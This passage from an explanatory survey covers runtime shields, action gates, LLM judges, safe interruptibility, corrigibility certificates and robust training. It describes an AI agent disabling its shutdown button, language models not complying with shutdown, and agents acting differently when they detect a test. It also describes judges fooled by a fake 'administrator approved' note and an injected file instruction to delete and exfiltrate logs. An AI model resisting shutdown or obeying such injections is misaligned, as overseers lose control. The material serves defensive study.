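If the network's command differs from k by more than 0.59, the shield sends k instead. With η = 0.5 and ω = 0.2, k is about −0.5, so the shield passes a command of −0.3 but replaces a command of 0.3 with k.

An earlier method used a polynomial with 15 terms for the same decision. Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on a range of control systems. Their shields corrected every unsafe command, ran in less than half the time and intervened about a third less often than the earlier method's.

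### Shielding only where the proof failed

A shield can take a lot of computation to run even if it rarely has to intervene. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks. On the simpler task, the five best agents had success rates of 91% to 97% and no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs for each of them that would lead to unsafe behavior. None of the hundreds of trained models that Corsi and colleagues analyzed was safe throughout its input domain.

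Adding a shield prevented all collisions in their tests, but with an overhead of 31 to 40 times. The shield replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of the checks made no difference. Corsi and colleagues therefore combined the shield with verification:

1. A sampling method divides the input domain into regions that appear safe and regions that do not.
2. The exact verifier Marabou checks every region that appears safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
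3. A further program groups the unsafe regions and describes them compactly, so that the system can quickly tell whether an input lies in one.
4. In use, the shield runs only for inputs in the unsafe regions.

Every input then has either a proof or a shield, so the guarantee still covers the whole domain. Verification happens before deployment and does not slow the system down.

In their 2026 robot system, Corsi and colleagues applied the same idea to the small network that chooses the final action. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 2.7% without the shield and were 0% with it.

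| Task | Share of input domain certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Steps on which the shield changed the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0.09% |
| Indoor navigation, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor navigation, off-the-shelf robot model | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

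The shield reduced success only slightly in three of the tasks. With the off-the-shelf model, however, success fell by 12 percentage points, even though the shield changed only about one action in 90. The replacement action is safe but not necessarily a good way to complete the task.

The 2026 certificate is also weaker than the 2024 one, because it relies on sampling without Marabou's exact check. In the simulated tasks, it shows with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. If the indoor robot visited all inputs equally often, at most about 0.4% of its steps would be both unsafe and unshielded. But if it visited some inputs 100 times as often as that, the bound would rise to 39%. The certificate therefore gives little assurance about a robot that spends most of its time in a few situations.

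Corsi and colleagues also tested a physical robot indoors. It had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. Its success rate was 61.1% in both cases. Eighteen runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15% with the shield.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

A shield must act based on what has happened so far, so it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. For example, "the vehicle never hits an obstacle" is a safety property because a collision happens at a definite moment. A shield can't enforce "every parcel eventually arrives", since a missing parcel might still arrive, however late it is.

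Fred Schneider established this limit for monitors of ordinary programs in 2000. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends it to agents, here meaning language models that call software tools to send emails, edit files or move money. Ray considers a gate that must approve each action before it takes effect. The gate must stop every violation and never block or change an action in a sequence that complies with the policy. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory and information to recognize violations.

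If a policy is not a safety property, some endless sequence violates it even though, after any finite number of steps, the sequence could still have continued in a way that complied. The gate therefore has no grounds to block any step, and the whole sequence gets through. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate must allow the payment because a confirmation might follow, but it cannot reverse the payment if none ever does.

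Developers can often replace such a rule with one that a gate can enforce, such as "no payment before confirmation". They can also set a deadline. "The parcel arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property, because any violation is visible after ten minutes. But blocking actions alone cannot ensure delivery, so the shield also needs a plan that it can carry out in time.

Most Simplex-style protection for self-driving cars deals with immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a framework that also checks whether a high-level command leaves the car able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

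Ray uses three policies for an email and payments assistant as examples:

- It must never email personal information to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a set total to any recipient in one day.
- It must send nothing after the user has revoked its access.

The refund limit described earlier rejects any refund above $100, but it does not stop an assistant from making a thousand refunds of $100 each. To prevent this, the gate also has to keep a running daily total for each recipient.

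Ray also considers whether software can check rules for mistakes before anyone uses them, for instance by determining whether the rules could ever block anything. Software can do this for rules such as daily limits and revoked access, though it may take a lot of computation. No general method exists for rules with two counters that can go down as well as up, because such counters can simulate any program.

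### When a language model does the checking

Ordinary code can enforce the rules about transfers and revoked access, but it cannot reliably tell whether an email contains personal information. Developers may therefore use a second language model as a judge. The judge scores each proposed action, and the gate blocks any that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions.

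Errors add up over a long task. If a judge misses 5% of violations and an agent attempts ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 40%, assuming the misses are independent.

Ray describes a way to choose the threshold from examples of violations so that the average miss rate stays below a target. The method relies on future violations being similar to the examples. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of which came from attacks. With a target of 5%, the method made every judge block everything. This mostly reflects the small amount of data, because Ray used only half of the attacks to set the threshold. With those 18 examples, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/19, or 5.3%, even for a judge that catches them all. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

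The guarantee also fails if attackers adapt. Ray added a short text to the attacks suggesting that an administrator had already approved them. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

Ray then ran an agent with and without a gate, for 949 episodes each:

| Gate | Actions blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
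| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger judge interfered much less, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

A gate can also cause new violations, because an agent whose action is blocked may try something else. In a comparison of 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray proves that recordings of an agent running without a gate are not enough, in general, to predict how well the gate will work, so developers have to test the agent and gate together.

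Conversations present the same difficulty because the harm may lie in the words themselves. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) built an observer model that checks candidate replies against external rules, given how the conversation has developed. It can filter a reply, request a new one or redirect the conversation. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They do not claim absolute formal guarantees, because the observer's assessment of the situation may be wrong and social norms are hard to state precisely. In their view, controls on foundation models offer either broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement of a limited set of rules.

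### A shield learned from logs

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid the need for a judge by reducing the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts that ordinary code can check. Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers choose the facts, such as whether the agent has permission to change files. The answers together form the abstract state. The engineers also list the states that each tool call could lead to.
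2. A program estimates from the logs how likely each outcome is, with a margin of error.
3. The program then calculates the greatest chance of harm that any agent could cause within a fixed number of steps.
4. If this exceeds a chosen risk budget, the program forbids particular calls in particular states, one at a time, until the risk is low enough. The agent may always stop and hand over to a person.

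The third step resembles the safety game, with probabilities in place of yes and no. Let V₀(s) be 1 if s is a harmful state and 0 otherwise. The greatest chance of harm within k steps is then

Vₖ(s) = max Σ p(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum covers every call that the shield allows and all probabilities p within the margins of error. Harmful states keep the value 1, and handing over to a person has the value 0.

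The margin for each pair of state and call is

β = √[(2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)].

Here n is the number of observations used, k is now the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the margins is wrong. With 4,000 observations, two outcomes, 96 pairs and δ = 5%, β is about 0.064. Each estimated probability could be wrong by about 3 percentage points, and halving this error would take four times as many observations. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the program allows for any probabilities over the listed outcomes, including a 100% chance of harm if harm is one of them.

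The calculation covers every agent that acts only through the shield, so developers can replace the language model without repeating the calculation, as long as the tools, permissions, environment and definition of harm stay the same.

Baheri and Wei tested the method in a simulated file system, where the task was to get confirmation and then change a production file. An agent could cause harm in two ways: by giving itself write access to the production directory before confirmation and then changing or deleting something, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did either.

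| Shield | State-action pairs forbidden | Chance of harm with the worst possible agent | Scripted agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei's method | 4.2% | 0% | 99% |
| Bayesian estimate of the probabilities | 8.3% | 0% | 99% |
| Count rule: forbid pairs seen fewer than 10 times | 80.2% | 0% | 99% |
| Treat the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 99% |

The last row shows why it is dangerous to assume that a hazard cannot happen because it is absent from the logs. The count rule is just as safe as Baheri and Wei's method but forbids about 77 of the 96 pairs instead of 4. The extra restrictions made no difference to the scripted agent, whose usual calls were already in the logs, but they could matter for a new agent that solves the task differently.

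Baheri and Wei then used the same shield with language models. They ran 150 episodes with the scripted agent and 150 with each of three Qwen2.5 models at each of two randomness settings. In 39 of each 150 episodes, a file that the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, between 0% and 84.7% of episodes ended in harm, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes did.

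The shield's effect on task success depended on the model. At the less random setting, the largest model (7 billion parameters) completed 55.3% of tasks with or without the shield. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 3.3% to 38.7% with the shield, because it tended to skip the confirmation step and went back to do it when the shield blocked its next call. The smallest model kept trying a forbidden call and never completed the task.

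All three models are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The guarantee does not depend on a model's ability, but a stronger model may be better at finding harmful actions that the abstract state does not capture. In this test, the state recorded only whether the agent was in the protected directory, had write access, had confirmation, and had made a destructive call. It did not record what the agent had read or what its messages contained, so sending a confidential file to a stranger would count as harmless unless the agent had already deleted something.

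The calculation also assumes that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on these facts and the next call, not on the rest of the history. Baheri and Wei tested this assumption on the logs. The test detected a problem in 4 of 7 cases when they removed the fact about confirmation, and in none of 15 cases when they used all four facts. But they point out that the test can only refute a choice of facts, not establish that it is adequate.

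Even a small dependence on history could matter. If it changes the probabilities by up to η in total, the bound on harm over T steps can rise by Tη/2. With ten steps and η = 0.01, the rise is 0.05, which is the whole risk budget in this experiment. The test could not have ruled out a dependence this small, because differences of up to about 0.2 could arise by chance.

The method assumes that an agent can always stop safely. This holds in the simulated file system, but an agent that stops halfway through transferring a hospital's records could leave doctors without the information they need.

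## Interruption and safe stopping

A shield checks one action at a time, and the main system carries on afterwards. An interruption ends or overrides a whole course of action, usually because a person has decided that something is wrong. After the delivery vehicle's shield replaces a command, the driving network can still issue the next one, but if a supervisor presses the stop button, the vehicle stays where it is until somebody restarts it.

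Interruption can therefore deal with faults that no single action reveals. A vehicle might deliver every parcel to the wrong address without coming near an obstacle. Each of its commands would pass the shield, but a supervisor who noticed complaints from customers could stop it.

### How interruptions bias learning

Interruptions can affect what a system learns from its rewards. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is what its designers want it to do. But it rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. If it could disable the shutdown button, it might learn to do that instead.

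Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias, since the remaining trips would all have taken place in dry weather. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. Normally the agent follows a policy π, and during an interruption it follows another policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, such as "stop moving". The probability that it takes action a at step t is

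θₜ I πᴵᴺᵀ(a) + (1 − θₜ I) π(a).

Here I is 1 if the situation or the operator's signal calls for an interruption and 0 if not, and θₜ is the probability that the agent obeys. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every rule about when to interrupt and every πᴵᴺᵀ, there is some sequence θₜ rising to 1 for which

V(best policy) − V(π) → 0.

V is the expected future reward, starting from the situations the interrupted agent reaches and assuming no more interruptions. The agent eventually makes the choices that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

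### Q-learning and Sarsa

An example using numbers from one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs shows why the learning algorithm matters. Suppose the delivery vehicle starts at a depot. It can make an indoor delivery, which earns a reward of 0.9 and returns it to the depot in one step. Or it can take a parcel to the yard for a reward of 1 and bring another back for a further 1. On half of its visits to the yard, a supervisor interrupts it and sends it back empty, for a reward of 0. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier (a discount factor γ of 0.5).

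Without interruptions, always using the yard is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and always delivering indoors is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With interruptions, the value V of the yard route satisfies V = 1 + ¼ + ¼V, because the return leg earns 0.5 on average and counts for half. This gives V ≈ 1.67, which is less than the 1.8 from delivering indoors.

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

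- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next, even if the supervisor imposed it.

In the example, they arrive at these values for the two choices at the depot:

| Algorithm | Drive to the yard | Deliver indoors | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
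| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 | Yard |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.8 | Indoors |

The figure of 1.4 is the average of 1.9 for returning from the yard with a parcel and 0.9 for returning empty. Sarsa includes the empty trips in its estimate and learns to avoid the yard. Q-learning leaves them out because its target always uses the value of the best next action.

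Orseau and Armstrong modify Sarsa slightly so that, after an interruption, the update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed. The modified algorithm then learns the same values as Q-learning.

### What the proofs leave out

A learning agent with this guarantee must sometimes ignore the button. Q-learning can discover that returning with a parcel is worthwhile only if the vehicle sometimes gets to do it, so the supervisor can't interrupt every visit. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is enough for the agent to ignore the button with probability c/√n on the nth visit to a situation, for some c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of ignoring the button on the 100th visit and a 1 in 100 chance on the 10,000th. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows learning.

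They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a program can describe. This is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. But the probability that the agent obeys an interruption at step t is 1 − 1/ln(t + 1), which reaches 90% after about 22,000 steps and 99% only after about 10⁴³. Developers can avoid this delay by finishing the training first, because a fixed policy that is already optimal for the uninterrupted task remains safely interruptible even if it obeys every time. However, such a policy can no longer adapt to changes.

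The guarantee does not cover agents that plan with knowledge of the interruption. The idealised agent plans ahead too, but as if nobody will interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive, interruptions included, is not safely interruptible in general. In the example, such an agent would deliver indoors, since 1.8 is more than 1.67. That is harmless, but the same calculation could lead an agent to disable the button. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one in which an agent can take a longer path to a button that switches off its interruption mechanism.

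*AI Safety Gridworlds* also notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of learning a table of values, are not safely interruptible without modification. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models. Tests since 2025 have found that some language models do not reliably comply with shutdown.

Even an agent that meets the definition is only indifferent to the button. It has no reason to disable the button or to keep it working. If the button's cable lay across the shortest route, the vehicle might drive over the cable and cut it.

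*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that groups of agents need a different definition of safe interruptibility, because interruptions can change the joint policy they learn. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem. A vehicle that will be switched off at 2 a.m. should put down its parcels first, but to do so it has to take the interruption into account, which their method prevents.

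### When stopping protects anyone

Even when an agent accepts interruption, a stop protects people only if someone or something notices the fault in time, the command takes effect, and the system can reach a safe state. A stop button, which some regulations require, helps only with the second condition.

Many human interventions would come too late. Suppose a remote supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice that the delivery vehicle is not slowing down, and the signal takes another half second to arrive. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels 20 m before it begins to react, so it needs 31 m to stop instead of 11 m. A supervisor has time to stop a vehicle that is wandering off its route, but the shield has to handle an obstacle 15 m ahead.

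The stop command may also fail to arrive. If it passes through the same software as the driving network, one crash can disable both, so it is safer for the button to apply the brakes through a separate circuit. If the button is remote, the radio link may drop. The vehicle can be designed to stop by itself when it has received no signal from the supervisor for a few seconds, but then any failure of the radio network stops every vehicle at once, wherever it is.

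Whether a machine can reach a safe state depends on the machine. A ground vehicle can usually brake to a standstill in seconds. A quadcopter that switches off its motors at a height of 50 m hits the ground about 3 seconds later, at roughly 30 m/s. An aeroplane without engine power can glide, but somebody still has to steer it to a landing site. Its safe state is on the ground, perhaps half an hour away, so interrupting the autopilot means handing over to another controller that can fly and land the aircraft. In Orseau and Armstrong's terms, that controller is the interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ. Their theorem holds for any πᴵᴺᵀ, so it does not guarantee that the aircraft will land safely.

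Standing still is not always safe for a ground vehicle either. A delivery vehicle that stops in front of a fire exit has avoided a collision but may trap people inside the building.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo driverless taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reports 1,593 stoppages in Waymo's own data, which may include several by the same car.

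The stalled cars were a hazard to people who had nothing to do with them. According to SFCTA, at least three got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day it describes, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited in the road for an answer, although nobody had ordered them to stop.

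This can happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,500 cars each send remote operators one question every five hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Two or three operators can keep up. If each car sends a question every ten minutes instead, the fleet needs 75 operators working without a pause. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot do the calculation with real figures.

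Waiting for a person failed here because many cars needed help from the same staff at once during the power cut, though it is a sensible fallback for one car on an ordinary day. The power cut also made help harder to reach. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out cellular networks, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a 911 dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

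Later that day, Waymo suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This was a true interruption, and it was better than halting in the lane because the cars had a safer place to stop.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but people will also check fewer of the decisions. Cars have still stalled since the change. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that Waymo cars caused widespread disruption again on 4 July 2026, though not necessarily for the same reason. NHTSA has identified "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

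### Certifying corrigibility for a limited time

Corrigibility is a broader property than safe interruptibility. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, neither prevents nor provokes its own shutdown, and ensures that any agents it creates behave the same way. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design for agents that take the off switch into account when planning.

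The design gives the agent five goals, weighted in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. If the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task reward lies between −1 and 1, acting without approval turns +7 into −7, a loss of 14. In exchange, the agent could gain at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 from lying less, having less impact and doing better at the task, so skipping approval never increases its total reward. Nayebi proves that the best policy under such weights always waits for approval.

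In San Francisco, cars waiting for approval blocked an ambulance. Nayebi proves more generally that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent. For example, a corrigible agent still does harm if its overseer approves everything.

The guarantee also weakens quickly over time if the agent has learned its goals imperfectly. Nayebi's bound on the chance of a violation within T steps is proportional to the error, multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹. With a discount factor γ of 0.3, which the proof allows, this sum is about 73,000 after ten steps. For longer tasks, the bound is therefore useful only if the error is extremely small.

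An attacker might also overwrite the five goals, and then somebody would have to check whether the modified agent is still corrigible. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide this for every agent and environment. The proof uses the halting problem in the same way as the earlier proof about the parked vehicle.

Nayebi avoids this problem by having the verifier check only whether the agent will violate corrigibility within the next H steps. The verifier simulates the agent in its environment many times for H steps, adds random noise to the results to protect confidential data, and certifies the agent if the measured violation rate is below one in four. The computation takes polynomial time, and the developer doesn't have to reveal the model's weights. Nayebi envisions horizons of thousands of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), about the length of current safety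 tests.

However, the certificate is weaker than Nayebi's theorem states. The theorem concerns agents whose chance of a violation within H steps is exactly zero, but an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would usually pass the test. A better test of this kind could not fix the problem in general. A fast test for zero risk would also give a fast randomised method for NP-complete problems, because it could be run on an agent that is built from a logical formula, like Yao's policies, and given random inputs. The test does work if the agent and its environment are both deterministic, because the chance of a violation is then either 0 or 1.

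For other agents, the verifier can get a useful statistical guarantee by leaving out the noise and rejecting the agent after a single violation. Under this stricter rule, 300 clean runs give 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1% per run. An agent right at that limit would still have a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 runs. These figures assume that the simulation matches real use and that the agent does not behave differently when it can tell it is in a simulation.

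A time-limited guarantee is more useful for corrigibility than for most properties. A vehicle can pass a one-second collision check even when a crash just after that second is already unavoidable. But an agent that really stays corrigible for H steps has not disabled its off switch, so when the certificate runs out, the operator can still stop the agent, or test it again from its current state and renew the certificate.

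## Distributionally robust training

Shields and interruption limit the harm a badly trained system can do. Distributionally robust training is meant to make the system itself go wrong less often when conditions change.

Ordinary training chooses a network's parameters θ to minimize its average loss on the training data, where the loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the network does on an example z. Robust training instead minimizes the largest average loss over an ambiguity set 𝒬 of distributions:

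minimize over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)].

E_Q is the average over examples drawn from the distribution Q. If the conditions during use match any distribution in the set, the expected loss is at most this maximum. If the set contains only the training distribution, the formula describes ordinary training.

### An example with two groups

Suppose that the delivery vehicle's camera network has to recognize people, and that 95% of the training images show bright corridors and 5% show dim ones. The developers are choosing between two networks:

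| Network | Loss in bright corridors | Loss in dim corridors | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0775 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.1025 | 0.15 |

A has the lower average loss, and B has the lower worst-group loss. If the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the two groups, the worst mixture consists of a single group, because an average can't exceed the larger of the two losses. Robust training therefore selects B.

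A narrower set might limit how common dim corridors can become. If their share is p, the average loss is 0.05 + 0.55p for A and 0.10 + 0.05p for B. The two losses are equal at p = 10%, so the choice between A and B depends on whether the developers think more than a tenth of the corridors could be dim.

If the training data contained no smoke, neither network's figures give an upper bound on its loss in a smoke-filled corridor. B's loss there could be 0.90, and A's might be lower.

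### Sets based on distance

Developers who cannot name the relevant groups can include every distribution within a radius ρ of the training data. They usually measure distance with an f-divergence or the Wasserstein distance.

An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same examples. With many f-divergences, including the widely used Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the set contains only reweighted versions of the training data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) approximates the worst distribution in a KL set by weighting each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ). For network A, the weight of dim corridors would rise from 5% to about 8% with τ = 1, and to 93% with τ = 0.1. No value of τ would add examples with smoke, because the training data contains none.

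The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance, often squared, that examples must be moved to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein set can therefore include distributions with examples that nobody collected. Most of the examples have to be close to the collected ones, but a few can be far away. With squared distance, changing every measured gap by 0.1 m gives an average of 0.01 m², and so does changing one gap in a hundred by 1 m.

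A larger radius is not always better. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) warns that a very broad set of distributions can make models overly pessimistic, because training prepares them for implausible ones.

### A certificate for small shifts

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, showed how to calculate an upper limit on the worst average loss in a Wasserstein set. For each training example z₀, their method looks for the changed example z that maximizes

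ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀),

where c is the cost of the change and γ is a penalty that discourages large changes. The network then trains on the changed examples. If φ is the maximum for each example, then with high probability every distribution within distance ρ of the one that produced the training data satisfies

average loss ≤ γρ + average φ + an allowance for sampling error.

Suppose that each example is a single number z, the loss is z², and every training example has z = 1. The cost is the squared distance and γ is 11. The most damaging change is from 1 to 1.1, which gives φ = 1.21 − 11 × 0.01 = 1.10. Leaving out sampling error, the limit is 11ρ + 1.10. At ρ = 0.01 this is 1.21, which equals the worst possible average loss. At ρ = 0.25 it is 3.85, but the true worst case is 2.25.

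Lowering γ to 3 would make the limit exact at ρ = 0.25, but in a neural network a low penalty makes the search for z unreliable. If the loss is smooth and the penalty is high, the quantity to maximize has a single peak, which a simple uphill search will find. With a low penalty it may have many peaks, and the search may stop at the wrong one, which makes φ, and so the certificate, too low. Sinha and colleagues therefore claim a guarantee only for small to moderate shifts and call their method a heuristic for large ones. For ReLU networks, finding the worst change is NP-hard, so they used smoother units.

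Sinha and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, where the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training examples. Their network recognized at least 99% of unaltered digits. It resisted imperceptible changes at least as well as networks trained with other methods, but it did worse against large changes. Training took five to ten times as long as usual. They caution that the allowance for sampling error may make the limit too loose for security-critical uses, and they left that allowance out when they compared the certificate with test results.

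### Robustness across known groups

Sagawa and colleagues built their sets of distributions from known groups. Their Waterbirds dataset places photographed birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land, so a network can do well on average by using the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize hair colour, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

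The table gives accuracy on test data, in per cent. Early stopping means ending training before the network fits the training data perfectly.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Robust training: worst group | Robust training with early stopping: average | Robust training with early stopping: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
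| CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Without early stopping, robust training made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. A large network can learn every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so its training loss is close to zero in every group. Robust training then has little loss left to reduce in the worst group, even though the network still fails on new examples from the rare group.

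Early stopping is a form of regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. This forces a trade-off between groups, and robust training favours the worst-performing one. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets. Regularization alone did not help. With early stopping and ordinary training, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 6.7%.

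These improvements are large compared with the loss of one to four points in average accuracy. However, developers must know which groups matter and label every training example by group. The test groups were also the same as the training groups, so the experiments do not show how the networks would handle a new group.

### Conditions missing from the training data

Researchers studying domain generalization train a network on data from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test it on a new one, such as sketches.

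*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods on seven image datasets. Each method had the same network designs and the same number of attempts to find good settings, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. With settings chosen using data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains, the best specialized method 67.2%, and robust training across groups 65.5%. Most of robust training's deficit came from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7%, against 41.2% for ordinary training.

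Their ordinary networks also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made the comparison. They attribute this to larger networks, more varied training images and careful tuning, which suggests some earlier gains came from comparisons with weak baselines.

Sagawa and colleagues tested on groups that were in the ambiguity set, so this does not contradict their results. A mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons contains no sketches, so the robust guarantee does not apply to sketches. Every domain-generalization method must assume that something stays the same between the known domains and the new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

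Later comparisons mostly found similar results. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective that significantly beat ordinary training overall, and several that did significantly worse in one of its two settings. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested a method that gives the classifier information about the domain. The method usually helped, but it gave little or no gain for the largest pretrained models.

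In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They describe the overall gains from specialized methods as marginal, but the results vary by task. In sentiment analysis, the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. In diagnosing motor faults, the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%, a useful improvement. But no method was reliably best. One that led in several tests of action recognition came last in fault diagnosis, so developers could not have used the first task to choose a method for the second.

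### Language models

By 2024, researchers were applying robust training to the stage where language models learn from human preferences. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the one people preferred, by a margin m measured relative to an earlier version of the model. The loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), always falls as m grows, so ordinary DPO keeps pushing the model towards complete confidence in every recorded preference.

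Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use separate ambiguity sets for changes in the mix of users or topics, changes in the wording of prompts, and changes in people's preferences. Their treatment of preferences is simple enough to work out by hand. If up to a fraction ρ of the preferences could be reversed, the worst-case loss for a positive margin is

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ρm.

For ρ below one half, this is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), where the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1 − ρ. If 5% of the preferences could be reversed, training therefore pushes the model toward 95% confidence instead of 100%.

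Jian and Yang tested their method on preferences about the emotion in a text. They changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and altered the scoring rule that stood in for people's preferences. With all three changes at once, a half-billion-parameter model trained with their method agreed with the new preferences 85.3% of the time, compared with 82.6% after ordinary DPO. In the worst group, the figures were 79.9% and 76.4%. Training only for changes in the mix of groups gave no improvement in this test.

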